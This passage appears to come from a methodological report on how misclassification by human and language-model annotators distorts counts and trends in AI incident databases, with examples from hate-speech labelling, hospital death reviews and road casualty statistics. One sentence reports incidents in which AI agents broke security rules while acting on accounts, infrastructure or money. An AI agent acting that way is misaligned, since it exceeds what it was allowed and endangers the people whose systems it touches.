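The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, but they were right on only 90.9% of them. Nine independent models with that accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that divide people. But a project that measures its labels against human judgement would still have these labels wrong, and checking with a second or third model would not reveal it.

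Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. It also reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

Models share standards as well as mistakes. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models and a group of people scored the same online comments on ten aspects of hate speech. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on nine of the ten. On whether a comment was hate speech overall, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people. The average weighted kappa between a model and the median person was 0.70, so the models seem to have been closer to each other than to human opinion. On a perspectivist view, high agreement among models could mean that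 they all fail to reflect the views of the same minority of raters.

Severity may be an exception to this uniformity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) had two models grade the seriousness of factual errors in 60,568 answers on a nine-level scale, and reports a weighted kappa of only 0.37, close to the 0.31 between the MIT reviewers. The two models disagreed partly because they treated long, heavily qualified answers differently.

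### Conclusions that change with the model

An analyst who uses one model must still choose which one and how to word its instructions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, using at least five versions of the instructions for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Testing whether a category's share of incidents differs between 2025 and 2026 is the same kind of comparison, with years in place of parties.

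A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Missed differences were more common than false ones. Even when a model's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on how large the model was.

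Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. More accurate models made somewhat fewer errors, but accuracy explained little of the variation in the risk of error. The wording of the instructions explained less than 1%, though it could still determine an individual result. By choosing among the models and instructions tested, an analyst could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences.

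Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how often people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions about it. They had first removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which weakens the finding because most tasks with a known agreement score then had perfect agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares individual texts instead, using 64 versions of the instructions for each model. The models' labels generally varied more between versions for texts that people also disagreed about. Labels for incidents that people find hard to classify are therefore likely to depend most on the wording of the instructions.

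The models in the 2025 study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and current models probably make fewer labelling errors. But fewer errors do not guarantee a better estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme, replacing the human scores for pupils' essays with scores from eight models. The original effect was 0.44. Every model's scores also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original. In the paper's second case, about Russian state television, some models' labels supported the original finding that officials tend to get credit for good economic news, while others suggested that officials tend to get the blame for bad news.

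Yang and Wang use a simulation to explain how this can happen. In it, three annotators label whether patients had a bad reaction to a drug, and the drug's true effect is 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed reactions among patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed reactions among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

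The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the true effect, and the two more accurate ones are further off, in opposite directions. How close an estimate comes depends on whether the annotator makes more errors in one of the groups being compared, which neither an overall accuracy score nor a kappa measures.

Even a correct total does not prove that the labels are good. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 500 tweets, 43% of which were hateful. Mistral labeled 75% of the tweets hateful, and Qwen labeled 71%. Three other versions of the instructions, including one that stressed safety and fairness, lowered these estimates only to between 65% and 70%.

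The third model, Zephyr, put the share at exactly 43%. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285, so its errors happened to cancel. If only 20% of the tweets had been hateful and Zephyr had made errors at the same rates, its estimate would have been about 33%.

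## What happens to counts and trends if labelling errors stay constant?

Missed incidents and false alarms affect a trend differently, so an annotator's overall accuracy isn't enough to work out how far the trend is off. The effects are easiest to work out if the annotator makes each kind of error at the same rate in every period. This is also the best case for a trend, because a change in labelling can't be mistaken for a real change in incidents.

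Two numbers describe the labelling errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly severe incidents that the annotator labels severe. *Specificity* is the share of all other incidents that the annotator labels not severe. The *true share* is the proportion of incidents that are severe under the standard the chart is meant to follow. *Constant error* means that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every period compared.

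### From the true share to the observed share

Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents in a year, and 100 of them are severe. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.8 finds 80 of those 100. If the annotator's specificity is 0.9, 90 of the other 900 incidents also get the label "severe". The chart then shows 170 severe incidents, or 17%, and more than half of them are false alarms. In general:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

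Epidemiologists use the same formula for diagnoses. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* has an example with the same true share and specificity but a sensitivity of 0.7, which gives an observed share of 16%. Lowering sensitivity by 0.1 therefore reduces the observed share by only one percentage point, from 17%. Lowering specificity by 0.1 would raise it from 17% to 26%, because there are nine times as many negative incidents as positive ones. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, likewise conclude that specificity errors usually distort an estimated share more than sensitivity errors.

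Collecting more incidents doesn't correct for labelling errors. With 1,000 incidents, the usual 95% confidence interval around the observed share is 14.7% to 19.3%. With 10,000, it narrows to 16.3% to 17.7%, but the observed share is still off by the same amount.

At these error rates, the observed share is too high when the true share is below one third and too low when it is above. Severe incidents probably make up well under a third of a database, so a chart of them would usually overstate their number.

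### Why a doubling looks like a 41% rise

The next year, the database adds another 1,000 incidents, and 200 of them are severe. The annotator's error rates haven't changed.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 ÷ year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Correctly labelled severe | 80 | 160 | 2.00 |
| Wrongly labelled severe | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |
| All labelled severe | 170 | 240 | 1.41 |

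The number of correct "severe" labels doubles, but the number of false alarms doesn't, and false alarms make up a large part of both totals. The observed share therefore rises from 17% to 24%, a factor of only 1.41.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to any change in the true share:

observed share = (1 − specificity) + J × true share

J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.7 here. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. The chart would show 10% of incidents as severe even in a year that had no severe incidents. Each percentage point added to the true share adds 0.7 points to the observed share, so the real rise of 10 points appears as 7. This shrinkage also helps explain why random errors reduced the drug effect in Yang and Wang's simulation from 1.0 to 0.62.

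As long as J is above zero, constant error cannot create a trend in a share or reverse its direction. If the observed share rises by more than chance would explain, the true share has risen too, and by at least as much. Readers who only want to know whether a problem is becoming a larger part of the total can therefore use the observed share.

Constant labelling errors are less reassuring for anyone comparing categories. In the table below, every category doubles, and the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for each one.

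| True share | Observed share | Apparent growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 10.7% to 11.4% | 1.07 |
| 5% to 10% | 13.5% to 17% | 1.26 |
| 10% to 20% | 17% to 24% | 1.41 |
| 30% to 60% | 31% to 52% | 1.68 |

The most common category seems to grow fastest, and the rarest hardly seems to grow at all. Better labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* considers events that are twice as common in one group as in another, at 10% and 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed ratio is 1.46 instead of 2.

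### Do stable errors cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when an analyst uses a fixed method to compare two periods. The bias from missed incidents does cancel if the comparison is a ratio, but the bias from false alarms does not. Without false alarms, the observed share is the sensitivity multiplied by the true share, so dividing one year's observed share by another's removes the sensitivity.

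| Sensitivity | Specificity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 17% | 24% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 19% | 28% | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 2.00 |

An annotator who found every severe incident but still raised false alarms would improve the estimated growth factor only from 1.41 to 1.47. An annotator who raised no false alarms would estimate it exactly, even after missing two thirds of the severe incidents. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show the same pattern. When tests missed infections at the same rate in both groups but raised no false alarms, the estimated effect of the vaccine was almost unbiased. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive (a specificity of 0.99), the estimate was noticeably too low in every scenario.

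The claim by Mengesha and colleagues works well in one of their case studies. Companies reported 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles to the US road safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Over the same period, the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell by about 42%. If companies had failed to report half of their crashes in both years, the true rates would have been twice as high, but the percentage fall would have been the same. Duplicate reports, which the regulator warns about, would also leave the percentage fall unchanged if they made up the same proportion of reports each year.

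The number of false alarms depends on how many cases fall outside the category, which may grow at a different rate from the number inside it. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the researchers estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million conversations had bad responses in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. If those figures were exactly right, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would count 2.08 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses would appear to rise by 92% instead of 67%, because there were five times as many good responses to mislabel in 2025. The share of bad responses would still fall, from 52% to 33%, so the study's conclusion that conversations became safer would still hold.

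A count can even show a trend where none exists. Suppose a database grows from 1,000 new incidents a year to 2,000, but the number of severe incidents stays at 100. The annotator finds 80 of them each year, while false alarms rise from 90 to 190. The count of severe incidents therefore rises from 170 to 270, or 59%, although the share of incidents labelled severe correctly falls. This can happen without any change in how the annotator works, and the risk is greatest for databases that are expanding quickly.

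Subtracting one year's share from the other's removes the constant 10%, but the result is still too small, at J times the true difference. No simple comparison removes both kinds of error.

### The same kappa with different trends

Studies of incident labels usually report agreement rather than sensitivity and specificity. To see how these are related, suppose two annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and make their mistakes independently. In the first year, they both correctly label the same 64 of the 100 severe incidents (80% of 80%) and both wrongly label the same 9 of the other 900 as severe (10% of 10%).

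| | B says severe | B says not severe |
|---|---|---|
| A says severe | 73 | 97 |
| A says not severe | 97 | 733 |

Raw agreement is 80.6% and chance agreement is 71.8%, so kappa is 0.31. The general formula for two such annotators is:

kappa = true share × (1 − true share) × J² ÷ [observed share × (1 − observed share)]

The denominator measures how much one annotator's labels vary from incident to incident. The numerator measures how much of that variation the two annotators share because both respond to the truth. J is squared because labelling errors weaken each annotator's response to the truth by the same factor. In the example, kappa is (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.49) / (0.17 × 0.83), or 0.31.

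The MIT pilot's reviewers also had a kappa of 0.31 for severity, but it was a weighted kappa on a five-point scale, pooled over ten kinds of harm. The example shows what a kappa of this size can mean for a yes/no label. The reviewers' actual error rates may have been quite different.

Two annotators with a sensitivity of only 0.34 and a specificity of 1 have a kappa of 0.32, almost the same as the other pair's. Each finds 34 of the 100 severe incidents, and about 12 of these are the same. Their labels show the doubling correctly, while the other pair's show a rise of only 41%, so kappa alone cannot show how far a trend is distorted.

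The full table of labels would not be enough to determine the annotators' error rates or the true share of severe incidents. The numbers above would be the same if about 396 of the 1,000 incidents were severe and each annotator found 43% of them without raising any false alarms. If the observed share then rose from 17% to 24%, the true share would have risen by 41%, as in the chart, instead of doubling. Walter and Irwig explain that two annotators' labels provide only three independent numbers, but there are five quantities to estimate: each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and the true share.

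Kappa can also change when the annotators' error rates stay the same. In the second year, when 20% of incidents are severe, it rises from 0.31 to 0.43 for the pair who raise false alarms and falls from 0.32 to 0.29 for the pair who only miss incidents. A project that measured agreement each year might wrongly conclude that the first pair had improved and the second had become careless.

Kappa is more useful for judging how much data it takes to detect a trend. Under the same assumptions, detecting a small change in the share requires about 1/kappa times as many incidents as it would with perfect labels. With a kappa of 0.31, it takes about 3.2 times as many, whichever kind of error is responsible.

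All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Walter and Irwig consider that doubtful, since clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same borderline patients. Two people reading the same incomplete news report may also make the same mistake, and language models often share errors. Shared mistakes raise kappa without making the labels more accurate, so the true error rates for a given kappa may be higher than those calculated from the formula.

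### Rare harms and preventable deaths

False alarms matter most when a category is rare. Medical researchers had this problem when they tried to count hospital deaths that better care would have prevented. In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable".

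Hayward and Hofer then allowed for the unreliability of the ratings and excluded patients who would probably have died within three months anyway, which left only 0.5% of the deaths. False alarms could account for a gap of that size. If 0.5% of deaths were preventable and reviewers wrongly put 5.5% of the others in that category, they would report about 6%. But the 0.5% also leaves out the patients expected to die within three months, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reviewers' errors alone.

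A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) defended the higher figure by noting that 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study. This is weaker support than it seems. If the reviewers in both studies found every preventable death but had a false alarm rate of 5.5%, true shares of 0.5% and 2.5%, a fivefold difference, would appear as about 6% and 8%. Reviewers elsewhere were no more consistent. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* puts the reliability of such ratings at about 0.2 to 0.3, in line with almost all earlier studies.

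In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues write that poor agreement between reviewers inflates the estimated share of preventable deaths. Their results suggest that it can also lower the estimate. Four doctors rated each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The reliability of a single doctor's ratings was 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A statistical model sorted the deaths into two groups and classed 8.4% as "possibly preventable". It estimated that a single reviewer would identify 25% of these deaths (sensitivity) and correctly classify 99.4% of the others (specificity).

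At those rates, one reviewer would call about 2.6% of deaths preventable, less than a third of the model's figure. This matches the actual ratings, since 51 of the 1,920 were above 50. If the true share doubled, the reviewer's figure would be 1.77 times as high. These doctors agreed very little, but their ratings would preserve most of the trend because their errors were mainly missed cases. The example is only suggestive, since the confidence interval for specificity runs from 54.6% to 99.7%, and Kobewka and colleagues doubt that all the deaths in the model's smaller group were preventable.

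Online platforms look for much rarer events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the flagged content is acceptable. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a doubling of the true share to 0.2% would appear as a 1.47-fold increase. This trend is therefore understated almost as much as the trend in severe incidents, even though specificity is 99.9% here and was 90% there. The understatement depends on how large the false alarm rate is relative to the true share.

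Pinterest's team therefore writes its instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as the model doesn't miss too many violations. It also treats unexpected rises as suspect until it has relabelled the same content and experts have checked the items that affect the estimate most. The experts usually find that false alarms are borderline cases rather than harmless content. A chart that includes them may still track something users dislike, but it no longer measures violations of the written policy.

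The same calculation applies to OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If its system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users without such signs, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

### A correct total can hide a wrong trend

Missed cases and false alarms can cancel out in a single year's total. Zephyr, one of the models that Kotte tested, missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, so J was only about 0.45, yet it correctly put the share of hateful tweets at 43%. If the true share had then halved, a model with the same error rates would have reported a fall of only 22%. An analyst who had checked only the original total would have had no reason to distrust the reported fall.

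Kotte's results for offensive language show that the more accurate model can be worse for measuring a trend. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets but wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral missed 31.2% and wrongly flagged 16.5%. Mistral scored higher, 0.75 to Zephyr's 0.63, on a standard measure that averages performance over the two labels. But if the true share of offensive tweets doubled from 10% to 20%, Zephyr's estimate would rise by a factor of 1.44 and Mistral's by only 1.24. Zephyr would therefore measure the increase better, even though it misses too many offensive tweets to be a good choice for finding ones to remove.

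### The highest of ten severity ratings

Combining labels can multiply false alarms. A chart in the MIT tracker places each incident by the highest of its severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. Suppose that for each kind of harm, the model gives a severe rating to 2% of harmless incidents. If these errors are independent, the probability that a harmless incident gets no severe ratings is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chart would then show about 18% of harmless incidents as severe, even though each rating has a specificity of 98%.

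This also weakens the trend. Suppose each severe incident causes one kind of severe harm, which the model recognises 80% of the time. When the true share of severe incidents doubles from 10% to 20%, the share on the chart rises from about 25% to 31%, a factor of 1.26. To keep the chart's overall false alarm rate at 10%, the model could wrongly rate only about 1% of harmless incidents as severe for each kind of harm.

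The real effect is probably smaller. The tracker's model rates all ten kinds of harm from the same list, so one exaggerated description could raise several ratings for the same incident. If the errors always occurred together, only 2% of harmless incidents would appear severe. Some ratings are also easy and may almost never be wrong. But adding categories partway through a series could still raise the number of incidents shown as severe, even if the model rated each kind of harm as before. With thirteen independent ratings instead of ten, 23% of harmless incidents would appear severe instead of 18%.

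## When can a change in labelling create a trend?

An annotator whose error rates stay the same every year can make a trend in a share look smaller but cannot create one. If those rates change, the measured share can rise while the true share stays the same or falls. *Changing error* is labelling error whose sensitivity or specificity differs between the periods compared.

Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year for two years, and 100 of each year's incidents are severe. The annotator labels 80 of those 100 as severe in both years. In the first year specificity is 0.95, so the annotator also labels 45 of the other 900 incidents severe. In the second year specificity falls to 0.90, and that number doubles to 90. The observed share of severe incidents rises from 12.5% to 17%, a 36% increase, although the true share stayed at 10%. An analyst who tested the rise for statistical significance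 would conclude that it was real, since chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 comparisons.

The slip itself looks minor, because overall accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 89%. When the true share stays fixed, the effect on the chart is:

change in observed share = true share × change in sensitivity − (1 − true share) × change in specificity

When the true share of severe incidents is 10%, a change in specificity moves the observed share nine times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. If specificity stayed at 0.95 and an annotator went from finding 80% of severe incidents to finding all of them, the observed share would rise only from 12.5% to 14.5%. If only 1% of incidents were severe and sensitivity stayed at 80%, a drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 would raise the observed share from 5.75% to 10.7%, an increase of 86%.

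A change in labelling error can also reverse a trend. If the true share had fallen from 10% to 6% in the second year, the measured share would still have risen, to 14.2%. The true share would have had to drop below 3.6% for the measured share to fall.

Changes in sensitivity matter more when a category is common, as in the drug simulation by Yang and Wang. By their formula, bad reactions occur in about 30% of patients without the drug and 50% of patients with it. The table treats the two groups as if they were two different years.

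| Annotator's errors | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 1.65 | 1.0 (true value) |
| Reverses 15% of labels in both years | 36% | 50% | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| Misses 1% of reactions, then 25% | 30% | 37.5% | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Misses 30% of reactions, then 3% | 21% | 48.5% | 2.29 | 1.43 |

The last column contains Yang and Wang's own estimates, and the shares follow from the error rates they chose. The annotator who reverses labels at random has a constant error rate, so the rise only shrinks. One of the two annotators whose errors change hides more than half of the rise, and the other exaggerates it.

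### Why agreement scores miss the change

Projects that measure agreement usually compare annotators working at the same time. Suppose two annotators in the severe incidents example both label everything in each year, with the error rates given above. How their agreement changes depends on whether they make the new mistakes independently or on the same items.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, separate mistakes | Year 2, shared new mistakes |
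|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 12.5% | 17% | 17% |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 81% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

If the annotators make all their mistakes independently, kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.31. This drop could serve as a warning, but a project that checked 150 incidents a year would probably miss it, because the margin of error on each kappa is more than 0.2. Both values are also within the range that incident studies report for difficult labels.

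The right-hand column shows a more worrying case, in which new guidelines lead both annotators to count the same 45 near misses as severe, while their other mistakes remain independent. Raw agreement stays at 88% and kappa rises to 0.58. A project that had rewritten its definitions to improve agreement would see this as a success, even though the revision had created the entire trend. Agreement within each year is not evidence that annotators from different years would agree with each other.

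Relabelling old items is a more direct check, but it takes many items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the "X rather than Y" style of writing in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. For papers from 2026, one annotator's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, and the rate was flat within each batch. This annotator also unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. Of these labels, 13 changed, but only two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to establish a shift.

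### New annotators and new recording rules

Replacing annotators is the most obvious way to change a labelling standard, but even a different mix of the same kinds of rater can produce a false rise, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 chatbot replies. Revised rules can also produce one when the annotators stay the same. A revision may create a trend even if it makes the labels more accurate, because the old and new figures then contain different errors.

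Britain's road casualty statistics are a well-documented example. Police officers used to decide for themselves whether a casualty's injuries were "slight" or "serious". By the end of 2016, many forces, including London's Metropolitan Police, had switched to software in which the officer selects the injuries from a list and the program assigns the severity. An officer who might once have called a broken wrist slight now records a fracture, which always counts as serious.

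Recorded serious injuries rose 9%, from 22,144 in 2015 to 24,101 in 2016. The Department for Transport (2017), in *Reported Road Casualties Great Britain*, warned that the two years were not comparable and estimated that the new systems had added roughly 5% to 15% to the 2016 total. If they added 5%, serious injuries would still have risen by about 4% under the old method, but if they added 15%, serious injuries would have fallen by about 5%. Uncertainty about the labels therefore left even the direction of the trend in doubt.

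The Office for National Statistics later helped the department work out an adjustment. Forces had switched at different times, so statisticians could compare casualties recorded under the two methods. They built a model that uses details of each casualty recorded the old way, such as age and type of road user, to estimate the probability that the new software would have classified the injury as serious. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many of those injuries would have been recorded as serious under the new method. The adjustment moves casualties between "slight" and "serious" but does not change the number of deaths or the total number of casualties.

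The statisticians had advantages that AI incident databases mostly lack: many thousands of casualties a year, a known date for each force's switch, and forces that had not yet switched for comparison. If every force had changed its method on the same day, a real change in injuries on that day would have been much harder to separate from the change in recording.

### New scales, models and prompts

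The MIT tracker replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale and new definitions meant to be less ambiguous, according to an update notice of June 23, 2025, *Incident Tracker* (2025). How the tool processes reports changed at the same time. The tracker's current page on harm, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, gives the newer scale and describes its criteria as quantifiable.

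According to the notice, the tool reclassified every incident that the previous version had labelled, to keep the dataset consistent. Keeping the old scores would have put two incompatible scales on the severity chart. Converting them would have been unreliable, because eleven levels don't divide evenly into five. A 7, for example, could become a 3, which falls below the tracker's threshold for severe harm, or a 4, which reaches it. Reclassifying prevented a break in the chart at June 2025, but a figure copied from the tracker before that date can't be compared with one copied afterwards, even if both are for 2023.

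In spot checks that Mylius reported in April 2025, about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. That figure is not an estimate of the error in today's ratings, because the scale changed two months later. The checks probably concerned scores out of 10, where one point is a smaller error than on the present scale, and the definitions have changed too.

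The tracker's model is due to change. Mylius had written that the tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, but in June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed Sonnet 4 as the current model while testing Sonnet 4.6. In its pilot, the Initiative identified Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as the strongest candidates to replace Sonnet 4. It plans to relabel the full archive, so the switch should not create a break in the chart.

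The alternative, using the new model only for new incidents, could badly distort a trend. The two of Kotte's models that differed most labelled 43% and 75% of the same tweets as hate speech. A company that switched from the first to the second would have recorded a 74% rise in hate speech with no change in the tweets. Rewording the second model's instructions would then have produced a fall, again with no change in the tweets. Kotte's models were small, and stronger ones would probably differ less, but even a small difference in how often models raise false alarms can outweigh a real change in a rare category.

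A model can also change without its user deciding to change it. Dobi and colleagues, who measure policy violations at Pinterest, list updates by model providers as a source of drift, alongside revised policies, revised prompts and changes in the content. They relabel old content from time to time when their definitions change. They also use a fixed version of a model "when possible", but a company that rents a model cannot keep using a version its provider has withdrawn.

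### Fuller reports about the same kind of harm

When one model relabels an archive, every incident has the same annotator, but some incidents have more evidence than others. Under the AIID guide by Atherton and McGregor, later articles about an incident are added to its existing entry, so an entry may begin with one short news story and gain a court judgment two years later. A model that reads the entry after the judgment is added may find an injury that it could not have found from the news story alone.

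Suppose press coverage was thin in the first year, so the annotator recognised only 60% of severe incidents, and fuller in the second, so the annotator recognised 80%. If the true share of severe incidents was 10% and specificity was 0.95 in both years, the observed share would rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, an increase of 19%. Fuller coverage could also lower specificity, since a longer file contains more speculation and more angry quotations. That would raise the observed share further.

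The most recent year on a chart has the opposite problem, because reporters and courts have had less time to establish what happened. Atherton noted in 2025 that some incidents come to light late, as investigations reach them. Recent severity can therefore look too low at first and rise as evidence accumulates, even if the annotator's standard doesn't change.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports from its tracker that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. A change of scale can't explain this trend if the tool has applied one scale throughout. But a model may well choose "negligible" when a report is brief and gives no details of the harm, and longer reports would then lead to fewer such ratings even if the harm were no worse. No published comparison distinguishes this explanation from a real increase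 in severity.

### Did human rights improve while the scores stayed flat?

Political scientists have argued over the same problem for more than a decade. Each year Amnesty International and the US State Department publish reports on human rights abuses, and academics use them to score each country. By those scores, respect for human rights hardly improved over several decades, despite the spread of democracy and human rights treaties.

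*Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argued that respect for human rights had improved even though the scores stayed flat. Monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse, so a government that behaved exactly as it had in 1980 would get a worse report in 2010. Academics could not correct this by applying their scoring rules consistently, because the reports they were scoring had changed.

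Fariss used a statistical model in which each country has an unobserved level of respect for human rights every year, and the scores are imperfect measures of it. The model lets the standard change from year to year for scores based on annual reports, but holds it constant for records of events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Fariss treats the two groups differently because researchers revise the event records when new evidence appears, whereas old State Department reports stay as they were written. When the standard can change for the report-based scores, the model shows a clear improvement in respect for human rights. If the standard is constant for all the measures, most of the improvement disappears.

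Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replied in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the result came almost entirely from the mass killings. They replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran Fariss's model and got the same improving trend. When they relaxed the assumptions so that every measure could influence the result to a similar degree, they found no improvement. They also questioned whether the standard had changed at all.

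In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019), Fariss replied that critics had looked for the change in the wrong place, because evidence that academics code reports the same way over time doesn't show that monitors write them the same way. Fariss also defended treating mass killing and lesser abuses as parts of the same underlying process of repression, and used simulations and further versions of the model to support the original conclusion.

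The experiment with random numbers shows that the trend in Fariss's model depends on a decline in mass killing, so anyone who doubts that torture declined too has little reason to accept the trend. But the experiment doesn't show that the monitors' standard stayed the same, and if the standard changed, the flat scores aren't good evidence of stagnation either. The scores alone can't settle the question, because a fixed standard with no progress and a stricter standard with real progress would produce the same numbers. Each side has to add an assumption about which measures are stable or how closely different abuses move together.

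An analyst of AI incidents could make a similar argument using deaths, which are easier to classify than most harms. If deaths stayed level while "severe" ratings doubled, that would be some reason to suspect a change in labelling. The death count would be weaker evidence about fraud or privacy harms, which may follow different trends.

### A larger share of ambiguous incidents

Error rates can change even if every annotator would still label any given incident the same way. Suppose annotators wrongly call 2% of clear non-severe incidents severe, and 22% of ambiguous ones. If the ambiguous share of non-severe incidents grows from 15% to 40%, the average false alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. Specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the chart shows the same false rise of 36% as before.

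The contents of the AI Incident Database (AIID) do change in this way. One group of incidents added between May and July 2026 involved AI agents acting on accounts, infrastructure or money, including in "adversarial and evaluation contexts". An annotator who reads that an agent broke a security rule during a test has to decide whether it did harm, nearly did harm or only showed that it could. Few incidents from 2018 required that decision. Relabelling the archive would not help, because the new incidents are themselves harder to classify.

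### Do people widen a category as it becomes rarer?

Psychologists have found that a change in the mix of cases can also change how people label a given case. In the first experiment of *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not.

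The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. It also persisted when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best, although in the statistical model the payment made the effect about 30% smaller. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed their idea of blue.

Two further experiments used judgements closer to those an incident annotator makes. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may therefore fail to notice their own success.

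If annotators widened their definition of "severe" as severe incidents became rarer, the labels in a harm database would hide the progress. Suppose the true share of severe incidents halves from 10% to 5% while sensitivity stays at 0.8. If the wider definition lowered specificity from 0.95 to 0.91, the observed share would stay at about 12.5%.

Later studies make it doubtful that annotators would respond this way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people online. Without feedback, participants widened the category as Levari's had. When the program showed them after each answer whether they were right, they narrowed it, calling fewer dots blue. This is probably because people who get feedback notice a growing proportion of false alarms and become more cautious, while those without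 it notice only how often they have been saying "no".

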